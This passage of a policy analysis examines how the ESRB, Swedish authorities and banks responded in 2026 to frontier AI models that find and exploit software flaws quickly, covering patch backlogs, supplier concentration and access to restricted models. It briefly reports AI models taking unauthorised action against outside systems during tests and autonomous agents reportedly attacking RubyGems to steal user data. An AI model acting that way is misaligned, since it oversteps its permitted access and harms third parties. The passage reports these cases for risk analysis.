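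The Riksbank considered Swedish financial institutions generally well prepared for cyberattacks. Since 2020 it has taken part in TIBER tests, in which hired specialists attack a firm's live systems as real attackers would. Unlike in the British simulation, the target defends itself. But most tests took place before models like Mythos existed, so good results from those years don't show how a bank would cope with attackers who can work much faster.

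Both authorities also reported progress on the crisis function that Sweden had been debating since 2024, which the Riksbank would lead from 1 July 2026. That date became the practical deadline for addressing FI's concern about overlapping responsibilities. The function would start work just as the authorities were becoming more worried about fast, simultaneous attacks.

### What the banks and the engineers recommended

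Finance Sweden, the bankers' association, raised a similar concern in its *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks* (2026), published in May. It asked for clear roles in the crisis function and wanted the Riksbank to define how the function would work during a cyberattack alongside the signals intelligence agency FRA, FRA's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and CERT-SE, Sweden's national team for IT incidents. It also asked for a new crime of "data interference", because Swedish law treats an attack that only blocks access to a website as hacking, even if nobody has broken into a system.

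Finance Sweden rated the cyber threat to banks as "elevated". Generative AI had made it easier to write malware and adapt it to a particular target, so more people could carry out sophisticated attacks, and those attacks did damage sooner. The association advised banks to put more effort into detecting intruders early and withstanding attacks, rather than relying on prevention alone. It also warned about employees entering customer data into outside AI services, a risk made worse by the lack of rules that FI had found in 2024.

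Attacks that overload banks' websites, however, had become less frequent since the summer of 2025 and were doing less harm, partly because the banks had improved their defences. Financial firms are also relatively well protected, and most criminals look for easier victims.

Those easier victims include the banks' suppliers. The association cited a 2025 breach at Marquis Software Solutions, a US company that provides customer and marketing systems. The attackers obtained customer data from at least 74 US banks and credit institutions without breaking into the banks' own systems. The British test is probably more relevant to these suppliers than to a large bank, since a small supplier with weak security is closer to the undefended network in the simulation.

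The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) looked beyond finance. In May and June 2026 a group of nine experts, led by Pontus Johnson of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, considered what Sweden should do over the next twelve months. They worked closely with the NCSC and AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. IVA's *AI-driven Cyber Threats*, an interim report from June, sets out five priorities:

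- **Speed:** Organisations should shorten the time between learning of a risk and acting on it, for instance by deciding in advance who may act during an incident.
- **Basic security:** They should keep track of their systems, control access, install updates, make backups and plan for attacks that succeed.
- **Governance:** Boards should know which services must keep running and which suppliers those services depend on.
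- **Cooperation:** Authorities and companies should share threat information faster, through contacts they have built before a crisis.
- **AI for defence:** Defenders should use AI to review code, find weaknesses and handle incidents, with people remaining responsible.

The group collected statements from existing international reports, asked experts whether they agreed with them, and adopted those with broad support. It produced no new evidence. The adopted statements are a good guide to what specialists agreed on in mid-2026, but a bank can't use them to decide how much more to spend or which weakness to fix first. Much of the advice is also familiar. IVA acknowledged this about the basic measures, but argued that AI had made neglecting them more damaging.

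The last priority was the largest change from what FI had found in 2024, when firms described just one AI system for cybersecurity. It also creates a new dependence on AI suppliers. IVA noted that Anthropic had suspended access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a directive from the US government, and advised organisations not to build critical defences on services they could not replace. A Swedish bank that relies on an American model to find flaws in its systems would need a second supplier, or staff who can do the work without the model.

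## The ESRB's warning of June 2026 and the reasoning behind it

On 24 March 2026, the ESRB's General Board judged that the risk of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure remained "elevated" because of international tensions (*Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting*, 2026). The summary of the meeting does not mention AI. Three months later, the Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe", the grade it had given in 2022 to the three most serious risks on its list.

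The ESRB attributed the higher rating to frontier AI models, whose capabilities it called a "structural increase in systemic cyber risk". Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview between the two meetings. The war in the Middle East can't explain the higher rating, because its announced end had made the Board less worried about macro-financial risks by June. Neither summary defines the two grades, so the change shows that the Board was more worried but not by how much.

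The ESRB gave its reasons in two documents. The legal text, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), is numbered ESRB/2026/3 and is six pages long. A longer accompanying note on frontier AI models contains most of the analysis.

### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

The ESRB's first point is that frontier AI models find critical vulnerabilities in widely used software faster and in larger numbers than before, including some in systems that experts had considered exhaustively tested. Such discoveries used to be rare and took skilled specialists, who would usually tell the manufacturer in private. The manufacturer then typically had 90 days to produce a patch before the flaw became public. The ESRB added in the note that developers had trained these models to write good code, not to find faults in it. Models trained specifically to find faults could presumably do better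 still.

Attackers also need less time to exploit the flaws they find. Writing an exploit and adapting it to a target used to take experts days or weeks. The ESRB put the time for a frontier AI model at minutes or hours. It called this a "collapse of defensive time buffers", where the buffer is the time defenders have to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

The patch itself can help an attacker, who can compare the repaired program with the old one to see what the manufacturer changed and therefore where the flaw was. According to the ESRB, even current AI models can consistently do this very quickly. Any bank that has not yet installed the patch still has the flaw, which attackers can now find. In the worst case, a firm would have to develop, test and install a patch in a critical system faster than an attacker could reverse-engineer it.

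Banks currently rank software flaws by how severe they are, how likely attackers are to exploit them and how much damage would follow. They fix the worst first and test each patch before installing it. This works as long as few flaws are critical. If many critical flaws arrive together, a backlog forms because each one needs its own assessment and test.

A single flaw can also affect many banks at once, because they use much the same cloud services, commercial programs and open-source components (software that anyone may use and change). Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the ECB, made a similar point in his November foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), citing rising cyber threats and "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors find shared dependencies.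 But the ESRB cautioned that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers, and that some firms don't have to keep one.

The last step is a loss of confidence. The financial system has so far relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom coinciding. It can keep working if ten banks lose their websites on different days. But if all ten fail together, or the payment system they share fails, customers can't tell which institution is next. They may then move their money, even out of banks that haven't been hacked, to one that looks safer, perhaps abroad.

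### The patching dilemma in numbers

The ESRB did not estimate how many patches a bank can handle, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a bank can test and install 20 critical patches a week, but 60 arrive each week. The queue grows by 40 a week and reaches 160 after four weeks. Even if no more patches arrived, the bank would need another eight weeks to clear the queue, while attackers might need only hours to exploit each flaw.

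The bank could test less. In the table, halving the tests doubles the number of patches it can install, and cutting them to a third triples that number. The invented failure rates are one patch in 200 with full testing, one in 100 with half the tests, and one in 50 with a third.

| Testing per patch | Installed in four weeks | Still waiting | Expected outages from faulty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
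| Full | 80 | 160 | 0.4 |
| Half | 160 | 80 | 1.6 |
| A third | 240 | 0 | 4.8 |

With full testing, the bank can expect to cause an outage about every ten weeks, and it leaves 160 known vulnerabilities open. The lightest testing lets it fix them all, but it can then expect to cause more than one outage a week. The ESRB described this choice between leaving systems exposed and reducing tests at the risk of "operational incidents and outages". It cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, as an example of the damage one failure in widely used software can do. Some estimates put the cost to the largest US companies alone at more than $5 billion.

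A bank can install the most urgent patches first and leave minor flaws for later, but this only partly solves the problem because frontier AI models can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. The bank has a similar problem once an intruder is inside its systems. Investigating before acting gives the intruder more time, while an immediate automatic shutdown may cut off a service that customers need.

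Andrew Bailey raised the same concern in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for cross-border risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Bailey expected more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and warned of new operational problems if firms' testing and recovery could not adapt.

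A real bank has more options than the one in the example. It can block outside access to a vulnerable program until the patch is installed, or use AI to speed up the tests. Some of the 60 patches may be for programs that outsiders can't reach. The dilemma becomes serious only if critical patches keep arriving faster than the bank can handle them. The ESRB gave reasons to expect this but no figures.

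### Four areas of weakness and three asymmetries

The ESRB identified four areas in which frontier AI weakens operational resilience: time, the capability of defenders, concentration, and the capability of authorities. Time refers to the patching problem. The capability of defenders covers whether firms can test their own systems with frontier AI and detect and stop attackers who use it. Concentration means dependence on software that everyone shares and on a few AI providers, which themselves depend on a few cloud companies.

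The question of authorities' capability applies to supervisors such as FI. To keep an outage at one firm from becoming a wider crisis, they have to decide what to expect of firms, design stress tests and prepare for failures while the technology keeps changing. The ESRB also noted that institutions find it hard to keep track of where they use AI, since it may be part of customer services, internal processes and suppliers' products.

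Frontier AI also widens three gaps, which the ESRB called asymmetries. One is between jurisdictions, because nearly all leading AI providers are in the United States or China. Mistral, a French company, is the only prominent one in the EU. A government that controls access to the best models could use that control to pressure Europe. The gap could also open within the EU if banks in some member states got access and their competitors in other member states did not.

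Attackers need less effort and face fewer constraints than defenders. They can hand the most skilled and laborious work to a model, so people who could not previously have threatened a bank now can. Defenders have to keep services running and follow procedures for every change to a system. They also have to maintain old systems whose designers gave little thought to security, and wait for suppliers to produce patches.

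Cyber defence tends to take a larger share of a small firm's income because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose the tools and the people to run them cost SEK 10 million a year, again an invented figure. That is 0.1% of income for a bank that earns SEK 10 billion and 10% for one that earns SEK 100 million. The ESRB worried that the "weakest link of the chain" could affect the whole system. It suggested in the note that firms might share the burden by extending existing industry initiatives to frontier AI.

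### Three hypothetical attacks

In an appendix to the note, the ESRB described three hypothetical attacks to aid discussion. It did not assign a probability to any of them.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use frontier AI to steal money or hold data to ransom. They target smaller banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies because their security is weaker. Some crypto companies go bankrupt and one bank enters resolution, the procedure for dealing with a failing bank. The wider system keeps working, but the financial harm spreads well beyond the firms that lost money in the attacks. Depositors move their savings from small banks to large ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, and investors want a higher return for lending to them.

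In another scenario, foreign intelligence services get the best models through contracts with AI providers and use them to spy on the EU financial sector. Within three months they have footholds in most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise. Foreign competitors receive the banks' plans and can anticipate their moves, so European banks do worse in tenders, earn thinner margins and gradually lose market share. The ESRB accepted that this would not immediately disrupt the system, so it is the weakest of the three scenarios as an example of systemic risk.

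In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a model. Intelligence reports wrongly indicate that the state will mainly attack the defence industry, energy and water. It instead attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems, which are hard to replace at short notice. At the same time, it runs a disinformation campaign to frighten the public, and it leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Backup arrangements built for single failures cannot handle so many at once, and key financial services suffer serious disruption.

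In all three scenarios, EU institutions lack approved access to comparable models. The scenarios illustrate how harm could spread, but they can't show that access would have prevented it, because the ESRB did not describe a scenario in which those institutions had access.

### Europe's access to frontier AI models

The ESRB's concern about access came from the events of that spring. OpenAI had also restricted access to its latest cyber model, through a programme called Daybreak that resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing. According to the note, most of the first users of both programmes were US institutions. The companies then admitted users from a few jurisdictions outside the EU, and later some EU institutions, though not in every member state. The ESRB did not name the countries left out, so its account doesn't show whether Sweden was one of them.

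When Anthropic suspended its latest models, citing US export controls that limited access to US nationals, the ESRB considered Project Glasswing "effectively halted". The ESRB concluded that EU institutions could not count on early access to future models. It thought the United States might permanently treat such models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, as governments once treated encryption.

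In September 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published a paper titled *When machines attack*. The paper calls this danger "sovereign access risk". One country's policy decision can affect firms in many others at the same time.

On the day the ESRB published its warning, the European Commission proposed a partial remedy in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission planned a "Blueprint" for the last quarter of 2026, with criteria for which European organisations should get access to advanced cyber models and under what security conditions. The Blueprint would also set out how the EU should respond if a provider or a foreign government withdrew access. The Commission would look into buying access jointly with member states. It also planned to set up a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity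 by the end of 2026 and, in 2027, an EU centre of expertise for evaluating models.

The Blueprint would be guidance and would place no new obligations on providers. The Commission has had stronger powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model taken off the EU market. These powers don't allow it to make an American company sell a useful model to a Swedish bank.

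Access had widened again by November, when Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity tasks (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Organisations working in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. It is unclear how many Swedish banks or authorities have obtained it. Those that want it need approval from Anthropic, an American company, and could lose access again if US policy changed.

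Chinese models offer another route. Users can often download and modify them, and nobody can easily withdraw a copy that a bank already has. They are also much cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), which summarised a study the ECB published in November. But the study found that only the most advanced models could manage the harder cybersecurity tests, and it still listed unequal access among the risks to well-defended banks.

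### What the ESRB asked for and what it left open

The ESRB addressed most of the requests in its warning to public authorities. It addressed boards of directors indirectly, by asking authorities to make sure that boards act.

| Who | What the ESRB asked or promised |
|---|---|
| Financial supervisors | Give appropriate priority to technology risk and reflect the warning in their supervision |
| Authorities responsible for payment and settlement systems | Adopt measures to ensure that these systems are adequately protected |
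| Operators of those systems, public and private | Thoroughly review and update their cybersecurity |
| Boards of financial institutions | Commit fully to reducing the risk, set clear responsibilities, plan timely responses and invest accordingly |
| The EU and its member states | Secure adequate and proportionate access to new frontier AI models |
| The ESRB itself | Monitor the models, reassess the risk every quarter and consider further action |

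The ESRB went further in its press release and called on the EU to scale up its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy" in this field. It also wanted AI companies, software makers, security firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source software to take part in a coordinated response.

The ESRB had promised to keep returning to the subject. On 4 December 2026, the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported in *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026) that the ESRB was again signalling danger to financial stability. The headline refers to a "triple shock" and mentions cyberattacks and AI.

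The warning contains few specifics. The ESRB did not set a maximum time for installing a patch or a minimum level of spending, or say how a supervisor should tell a well-prepared bank from a badly prepared one. Some of this was unavoidable, since a general warning covers everything from a large bank to a small pension fund.

The ESRB's silence on the patching dilemma is harder to excuse. In the note, it listed the rules on testing and approving system changes among the things that slow defenders down, but in the warning it did not say whether supervisors should relax those rules in an emergency or tolerate more outages in return for faster patching. If a bank shortens its tests and its payment service goes down as a result, the supervisor that urged it to patch quickly may hold it responsible for the outage.

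The ESRB also offered little on software makers, although a bank can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't written. It referred to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but the law will not apply in full until December 2027. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported in early December on calls for authorities to act against poor patching by large technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers.

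### How much evidence the ESRB had

The ESRB acknowledged in a footnote to the note that there are "limited data on the real-world application" of frontier AI models, but said the available evidence is broadly consistent and indicates that the models can find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious. That is a reasonable answer about finding flaws. But much of the evidence came from the companies that make the models and from controlled tests such as the British one, and it is much less informative about how often attacks on banks will succeed.

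In another footnote, the ESRB qualified the claim that attacks can be "fully automated", explaining that the model need not carry out the whole attack itself. Attackers can build it into a chain of programs that then runs without human intervention. In the legal text, the ESRB wrote more simply of models "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks". A board member who reads only the six-page warning will get a firmer impression than the note supports.

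Data on cyberattacks were still poor five months later. For the ECB's November study, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn (2026) used a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, they warned that it omits many ransomware attacks carried out for money, a type of attack that the ESRB included in its mildest scenario. The database also adopted broader inclusion rules in February 2023, which may account for part of the later rise in recorded attacks, and recent incidents are often added late. Nobody can therefore use it to measure how much AI has added to the danger for banks.

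The support for the ESRB's argument gets weaker at each step. Tests and software repairs give good grounds for believing that models find flaws and write exploits quickly. An overloaded patching process is plausible, but its likelihood depends on volumes that the ESRB did not estimate. The ESRB relied on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios to argue that many institutions could fail together and that a loss of confidence could follow.

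A supervisor could still reasonably act on this evidence, because better data would come mainly from successful attacks. The Financial Stability Board had reached a similar view by the end of August. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that Bailey's letter urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or shared suppliers. By then, AI models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems during tests by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. These cases suggest that the danger extends beyond simulated networks, though they don't show what would happen at a well-defended bank.

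### Whether attackers gain first

The ESRB's most disputable claim is about timing. It expected attackers to benefit in the short to medium term and defenders to catch up gradually over the next few years. In the long run it expected AI's defensive uses to outweigh its offensive ones, as it said had happened with earlier technologies.

One objection is that restricted access gives defenders a head start, because they had the models first through Project Glasswing. If software makers find and fix flaws before criminals have anything comparable, the criminals will have fewer flaws to use. AI can also check new programs before release, when mistakes are easy to correct and no customer has to install a patch.

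The ESRB's argument is that finding a flaw doesn't remove it. A software maker may find a flaw in an hour, but thousands of firms still have to test and install the patch, and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore help attackers more while patches remain slow to install. This argument is stronger for the old systems that many banks still run than for new software, which its makers can check before release.

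*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin that the BIS published on 20 July, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that costs "may favour attackers". It argues that the medium-term effect depends on who has access to the best tools, who has the computing power to run them, and who has an economic reason to use them. Authorities can influence at least some of these factors, so any advantage attackers have need not last for a fixed number of years.

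The ECB study suggests that defenders will not have a long head start. It found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months of Mythos's release in April, which is little time for a bank that changes its systems slowly. Since only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests, cheap models will probably threaten firms that have neglected ordinary weaknesses sooner than they threaten well-defended ones. That fits the ESRB's concern about small institutions.

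The ESRB was not entirely clear in its warning about how long the danger would last. In one passage it raised the possibility of a "permanent increase in systemic cyber risk", and in another it described a "transitional period" of elevated risk. The two are compatible if attacks stay more frequent permanently but defences improve enough to contain them. Still, a board choosing between a one-off programme and a lasting rise in its security budget would want to know which the ESRB expected.

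### A new risk or a faster version of an old one

The ESRB called frontier AI a "paradigm shift" in cybersecurity, although its 2020 report on systemic cyber risk had already identified speed, scale and malicious intent as reasons why cyber incidents spread. In the warning, the ESRB wrote that frontier AI models are a new source of contagion and also amplify existing sources.

Most other institutions put more weight on the acceleration. *When machines attack* concludes that frontier AI does not fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience, but that firms must apply established practices much faster and more intensively. The main concern in the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) is the larger "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can do and how quickly it can spread through shared systems. The Banco de España was also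 measured in the spring. Its *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) considers AI together with quantum computing and calls for "at least a partial reassessment" of security strategies.

The methods of attack are probably not new. Criminals exploited unpatched software long before Mythos, and the remedies the ESRB discussed, such as faster patching, better testing and more attention to suppliers, are also familiar. This suggests that supervisors can do much of the work with the rules they already have.

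Even so, a gradual acceleration can have abrupt effects. The bank in the example can keep up with 20 critical patches a week, but if 21 arrive every week, its backlog keeps growing. Supervisors would therefore need to know how close each bank is to its limit, which they can't infer from the number of attacks it has suffered so far.

The dependence on foreign AI providers is newer. Swedish banks have long bought American software, but until 2026 they had little reason to fear that a US export rule could take away one of their best tools for finding security flaws while attackers kept their own. Faster patching doesn't solve that problem, and neither FI nor the Riksbank can solve it alone.

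## What FI and the Riksbank asked of Swedish firms in July 2026

In July 2026, FI and the Riksbank made two non-binding requests to Swedish financial firms and left them to work out most of the details. On 1 July they urged firms to take note of new advice on AI and cybersecurity from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 7 July, when the ESRB published its warning, they asked firms to give the risks priority. On 9 July the government made the NCSC the national coordinator for AI-driven cyber threats.

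### The notice of 1 July

The first request is a short notice on the Riksbank's website, *The financial sector is urged to take note* (2026), last updated on 1 July. The Riksbank made the request jointly with FI and gave the same reason as in its May stability report, that frontier AI models make cyberattacks quicker and easier. In that report it had told institutions that had fallen behind to catch up quickly, and now it could also tell them where to find advice.

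The NCSC's recommendations have two parts, one for policymakers and management and one with in-depth technical advice. Olof Sandstedt, who heads the Riksbank's Financial Stability Department, called AI "as much a technical challenge as it is a management issue".

Both technicians and managers need advice. A technician may see that a payment server needs a patch tonight, for example, but usually can't decide alone to stop card payments for two hours on a Friday evening. A manager can make that decision, but may not understand why the patch can't wait until Monday. Attackers may leave them no time to discuss it, so the firm has to decide in advance who may stop which service, and on what grounds.

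The notice on the Riksbank's page states whom the advice is for but does not list the individual measures. FI and the Riksbank urged firms to "take note" of the recommendations, which a firm could do without changing anything. Global Relay's *Sweden issues AI-related cybersecurity guidance amid EU-wide warning*, a trade press article, made the request sound stronger, reporting that the two authorities had endorsed the recommendations and urged the sector to "follow through".

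The engineering academy's expert group worked closely with the NCSC, but its June report is not NCSC policy. According to IVA (2026), the group's members took part in a personal capacity and did not necessarily endorse all of the report's wording. They planned a more detailed follow-up.

### The NCSC's further advice in November

The NCSC added to its advice on 27 November, after several countries had reported attacks on energy, finance and health care with a tool called Artex. CERT-SE's *AI-assisterade cyberangrepp och vikten av grundläggande cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026) describes Artex as an open-source framework, not an AI model. It connects AI models to the tools that penetration testers use to find weaknesses by trying to break into a system. This automates the testers' work, and attackers can use it in the same way.

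The NCSC warned that detection based on technical indicators was becoming less effective. An indicator is a trace of an earlier attack, such as the internet address it came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Normally one victim finds the trace and shares it so that others can block it. If an automated attack is over within hours, the warning may reach the next victim too late. A bank therefore also has to look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee's account opening hundreds of files at night.

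Other points were mainly for managers. The NCSC advised organisations to be ready to take drastic decisions at short notice, and said the speed of such attacks might require more staff and greater vigilance. Organisations also need people who can handle and investigate an incident, possibly from an outside supplier. A firm planning to use one should probably sign the contract beforehand, because in the kind of attack the ESRB fears, many firms would call the same few specialists at once.

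The NCSC considered these attacks consistent with its assessment earlier in the year that AI-supported attacks would probably become more common and more sophisticated. John Billow, the centre's head, said Swedish organisations could expect such attacks too.

CERT-SE, the national team for IT incidents, moved into the NCSC from the Swedish civil defence agency on 1 July, the day of the Riksbank's notice. Its emails include urgent notices about serious vulnerabilities. CERT-SE's *Fortsätt att få våra utskick* (2026) told subscribers that they had to give their consent again to keep receiving the emails, because a new authority would be handling their personal data. A small insurer has fewer sources of such information than a large bank, and one that overlooked the message could have lost one of its few free ones just as FI and the Riksbank were asking it to be more alert.

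### The joint statement of 7 July

The Riksbank released the same statement as Finansinspektionen at 11:30 on 7 July, with small differences in wording. Each authority put its own head's comment first.

Most of the statement describes the ESRB's warning. In one sentence, FI and the Riksbank asked firms to prioritise identifying, managing and mitigating the risks, and to "continue strengthening their operative resilience". By writing "continue", the authorities assumed that firms had already begun. This agrees with the Riksbank's view in May that Swedish institutions were generally well prepared, but the request gives little direction to those that were not.

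FI and the Riksbank were less clear about which risks they meant. The statement opens with AI models that find flaws in critical software and ways to exploit them, so the request must cover at least outside attacks. Johan Almenberg, FI's Director General, spoke more broadly of "AI-related risks and cybersecurity threats". Firms could read this as including their own use of AI, such as employees pasting customer data into a chatbot. FI had found in 2024 that most firms had no rules for that. A cautious firm would cover both, but a firm with little money would have reason to start with outside attacks, the subject of the ESRB's warning.

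Almenberg also said that firms must "assume that disruptions will occur" and therefore build resilience. He was asking them to plan for their defences failing, as well as trying to prevent it. In an invented example, a firm with a 20% chance each year of a serious ten-day outage would lose two days a year on average. If better defences halved the chance, the expected loss would fall to one day. If the firm kept its present defences but learned to recover in two days, the loss would fall to 0.4 days.

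Other figures could favour prevention, and a firm needs some of both. But quick recovery helps regardless of what caused the outage, including a faulty patch or a supplier failure, which defences against intruders would not stop. That matters if firms install patches faster and test them less.

However, recovery can't undo a theft of data. In September, CERT-SE (2026) relayed press reports that fraudsters had used false emails to steal personal data from Revolut, a British financial technology company with about 80 million customers, some of them in Sweden. Neither excellent backups nor faster patching would have prevented this. Almenberg's advice is much more useful against attacks that stop a service than against attacks that copy information.

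Finansinspektionen said little about its own plans. Almenberg said operational resilience was "also a priority area" in its supervision. FI had already included technology risk among its priorities in February, so the comment did not necessarily mean new inspections. The ESRB had asked supervisors to reflect the warning in their work, and the joint statement repeats that request twice without explaining how FI would meet it.

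Erik Thedéen, Governor of the Riksbank, stressed that the risks often cross national borders and that geopolitical tensions make them harder to deal with. A Swedish insurer may run an American program in a data centre in another EU country, and the attacker may be in yet another country. FI can examine the insurer, but it has much less influence over the software maker, the data centre operator or the attacker. Thedéen therefore welcomed an EU-level warning, but noted that the problem was global.

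Thedéen added that authorities in Sweden and abroad were in "close dialogue" with financial institutions about their capacity to manage the risks. The government described no such talks in April, so his comment is the first sign of them, although he named no firms. If the authorities talk mostly to large banks, as seems likely, a small insurer may have to rely on the statement's text, without the chance those banks have to ask what it means for them.

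### What the statement left out

FI and the Riksbank gave no deadline and did not ask firms to submit a form, a plan or a reply. They set no measurable standard, such as a maximum number of days for installing a critical patch or restoring a payment service. They asked the same of banks and insurers. They did not say what would happen to a firm that did nothing.

The statement does not mention DORA, whose duties apply to firms regardless. It cites the European Central Bank (ECB) letter, which did contain a deadline, only as a sign that others shared the concern. The only practical guidance it mentions for Swedish firms comes from the NCSC.

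The joint statement from FI and the Riksbank also did not mention boards, although the ESRB had asked authorities to make sure that boards act. It addressed "financial institutions" as a whole. A board that wanted to know its own duties had to go back to the 1 July notice and find the NCSC's advice for management, or read the ESRB's warning.

### What a large bank and a small insurer might do

How the request applies to a particular firm is therefore open to interpretation. The table gives one interpretation for two invented firms: a large bank with its own developers and security staff, and an insurer with 40 employees that rents its main computer system from a supplier. The steps are inferences from the request, and FI and the Riksbank did not prescribe them.

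| Part of the request | Large bank | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Count how many critical patches it can test and install in a week, and find the programs that several important services share | List the few systems it can't work without, and ask each supplier how quickly it installs critical patches |
| Manage them | Decide which patches may skip part of the normal testing, and who may shut down a service at night | Name one manager and a deputy who can decide, and keep the suppliers' emergency numbers on paper |
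| Mitigate them | Use AI to search its own code for flaws, and separate old systems from the rest of the network | Require a second proof of identity at login, remove old accounts, and keep a backup that an intruder can't reach |
| Strengthen resilience | Practise running payments with a main system down, including a case in which other banks fail as well | Practise paying urgent claims from a recent copy of the policy register |

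The first task is probably the hardest for the bank, because it has thousands of programs and its limits depend on people as well as machines. In the earlier example, the managers need to know that the bank can handle 20 critical patches a week before they can decide whether to hire more testers or accept shorter tests. The limit may be somewhere they did not expect. If only two employees understand an old payment system, for example, faster testing software will not help much.

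SEB and Swedbank had a further reason to be specific. According to the joint statement, the ECB sent its letter to the heads of the institutions it supervises. These include the two banks' Baltic subsidiaries, which probably had to prepare for the ECB's October deadline while their parent companies in Stockholm had no deadline. If a group uses the same systems in Tallinn and Stockholm, it would make little sense to plan less carefully in Stockholm, so the ECB's letter may have influenced some Swedish banks more than the request from their own authorities.

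The insurer can do little of the technical work itself. It can't patch a program that its supplier runs, and it may have no influence over a supplier with hundreds of larger customers. But it can ask when the supplier last restored its systems from a backup and how long that took. If the supplier doesn't know, the insurer may need a better contract, another supplier, or a way to work for a week without the system.

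An insurer usually has more time than a bank during an outage. Shops and customers notice at once if card payments stop, while many insurance claims can wait two days without much harm. Some are urgent, such as when a customer is ill abroad and needs the insurer to guarantee a hospital bill. An insurer may also hold customers' medical details, which makes data theft a more serious danger than a short outage. A bank and an insurer would therefore sensibly set different priorities in response to the request, even though its wording is the same for both.

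### The government's assignment to the NCSC

On 9 July the government gave the signals intelligence agency FRA, which includes the NCSC, an assignment that applied well beyond finance. The decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), required the NCSC to coordinate Sweden's work on preventing, detecting and handling AI-driven cyber threats. The centre was to coordinate the analysis of risks, vulnerabilities and dependencies, identify the measures needed, and promote a common Swedish position in European and international forums. It also became the national contact point for companies that make advanced AI models.

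The government's reasoning was close to the ESRB's, but it added that existing ways of analysing and ranking vulnerabilities were struggling to keep up with the number of new ones. Part of that work is adding details to a bare report of a flaw, such as which products have it and how serious it is. If nobody does this centrally, every bank and insurer has to do it alone.

Carl-Oskar Bohlin, the Minister for Civil Defence, described the assignment as part of a larger effort. According to Nordic Defence Sector, he said the government was investing about a billion kronor in cybersecurity across society, and that progress in AI "now compels us to accelerate our efforts". The decision itself includes no new money and requires any proposals for further work to fit within the agency's expected budget.

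The NCSC's role as contact point could help with access to restricted models, a problem that FI and the Riksbank can't solve alone. An authority that speaks for the whole country might have more success with an American company than a single bank would. However, the decision doesn't explicitly give the NCSC this task.

The other problem arises when an AI company's own systems cause harm. CERT-SE's September newsletter also relayed reports that autonomous agents from OpenAI had attacked RubyGems, an online service for software developers, in May and tried to steal user data. If something similar happened to a Swedish company, the NCSC would be the natural authority to call the AI company, but without an established contact it could lose hours finding the right person.

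Finance Sweden asked in May for clear roles, but the assignment did not settle who leads during an attack on the financial sector. The Riksbank was due to lead a new crisis function for finance from 1 July, FI is Sweden's contact point in the EU framework for large cyber incidents, and the NCSC now coordinates work on AI-driven threats. In its decision, the government told the NCSC to cooperate with the authorities concerned but did not mention the crisis function. It sent a copy to FI and more than a dozen other agencies, but not to the Riksbank. This may mean little, because the Riksbank answers to parliament and can work with the NCSC anyway.

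The NCSC had to report by 13 November and propose how to continue. The government asked for an oral report to its own offices, so the NCSC did not have to write one that banks or the public could read. CERT-SE's summary of the NCSC's new advice, published 17 days after the deadline, does not mention the report or any proposals.

The NCSC, AI Sweden and others invited organisations to a seminar on 22 October about managing vulnerabilities when attackers use AI. In September the government instructed FRA and the Armed Forces, in *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen*, to start developing a national cybersecurity capability that uses AI. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats*, this includes a pilot in which FRA tries out AI tools to support critical operations in the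 private and public sectors. Payments would be an obvious candidate. For a bank that can't get a leading model on its own, such a programme could be more useful than further advice.

### The case for and against a general request

The early press coverage gave little idea of what firms thought. Andersen (2026), in *AI hotar finanssystemet*, quoted Almenberg and Thedéen on 10 July but no bank or insurer. Finance Sweden had already given banks advice close to Almenberg's in its May threat assessment, so its members had little reason to object to the July request. The assessment covers banks, so it does not show what insurers thought.

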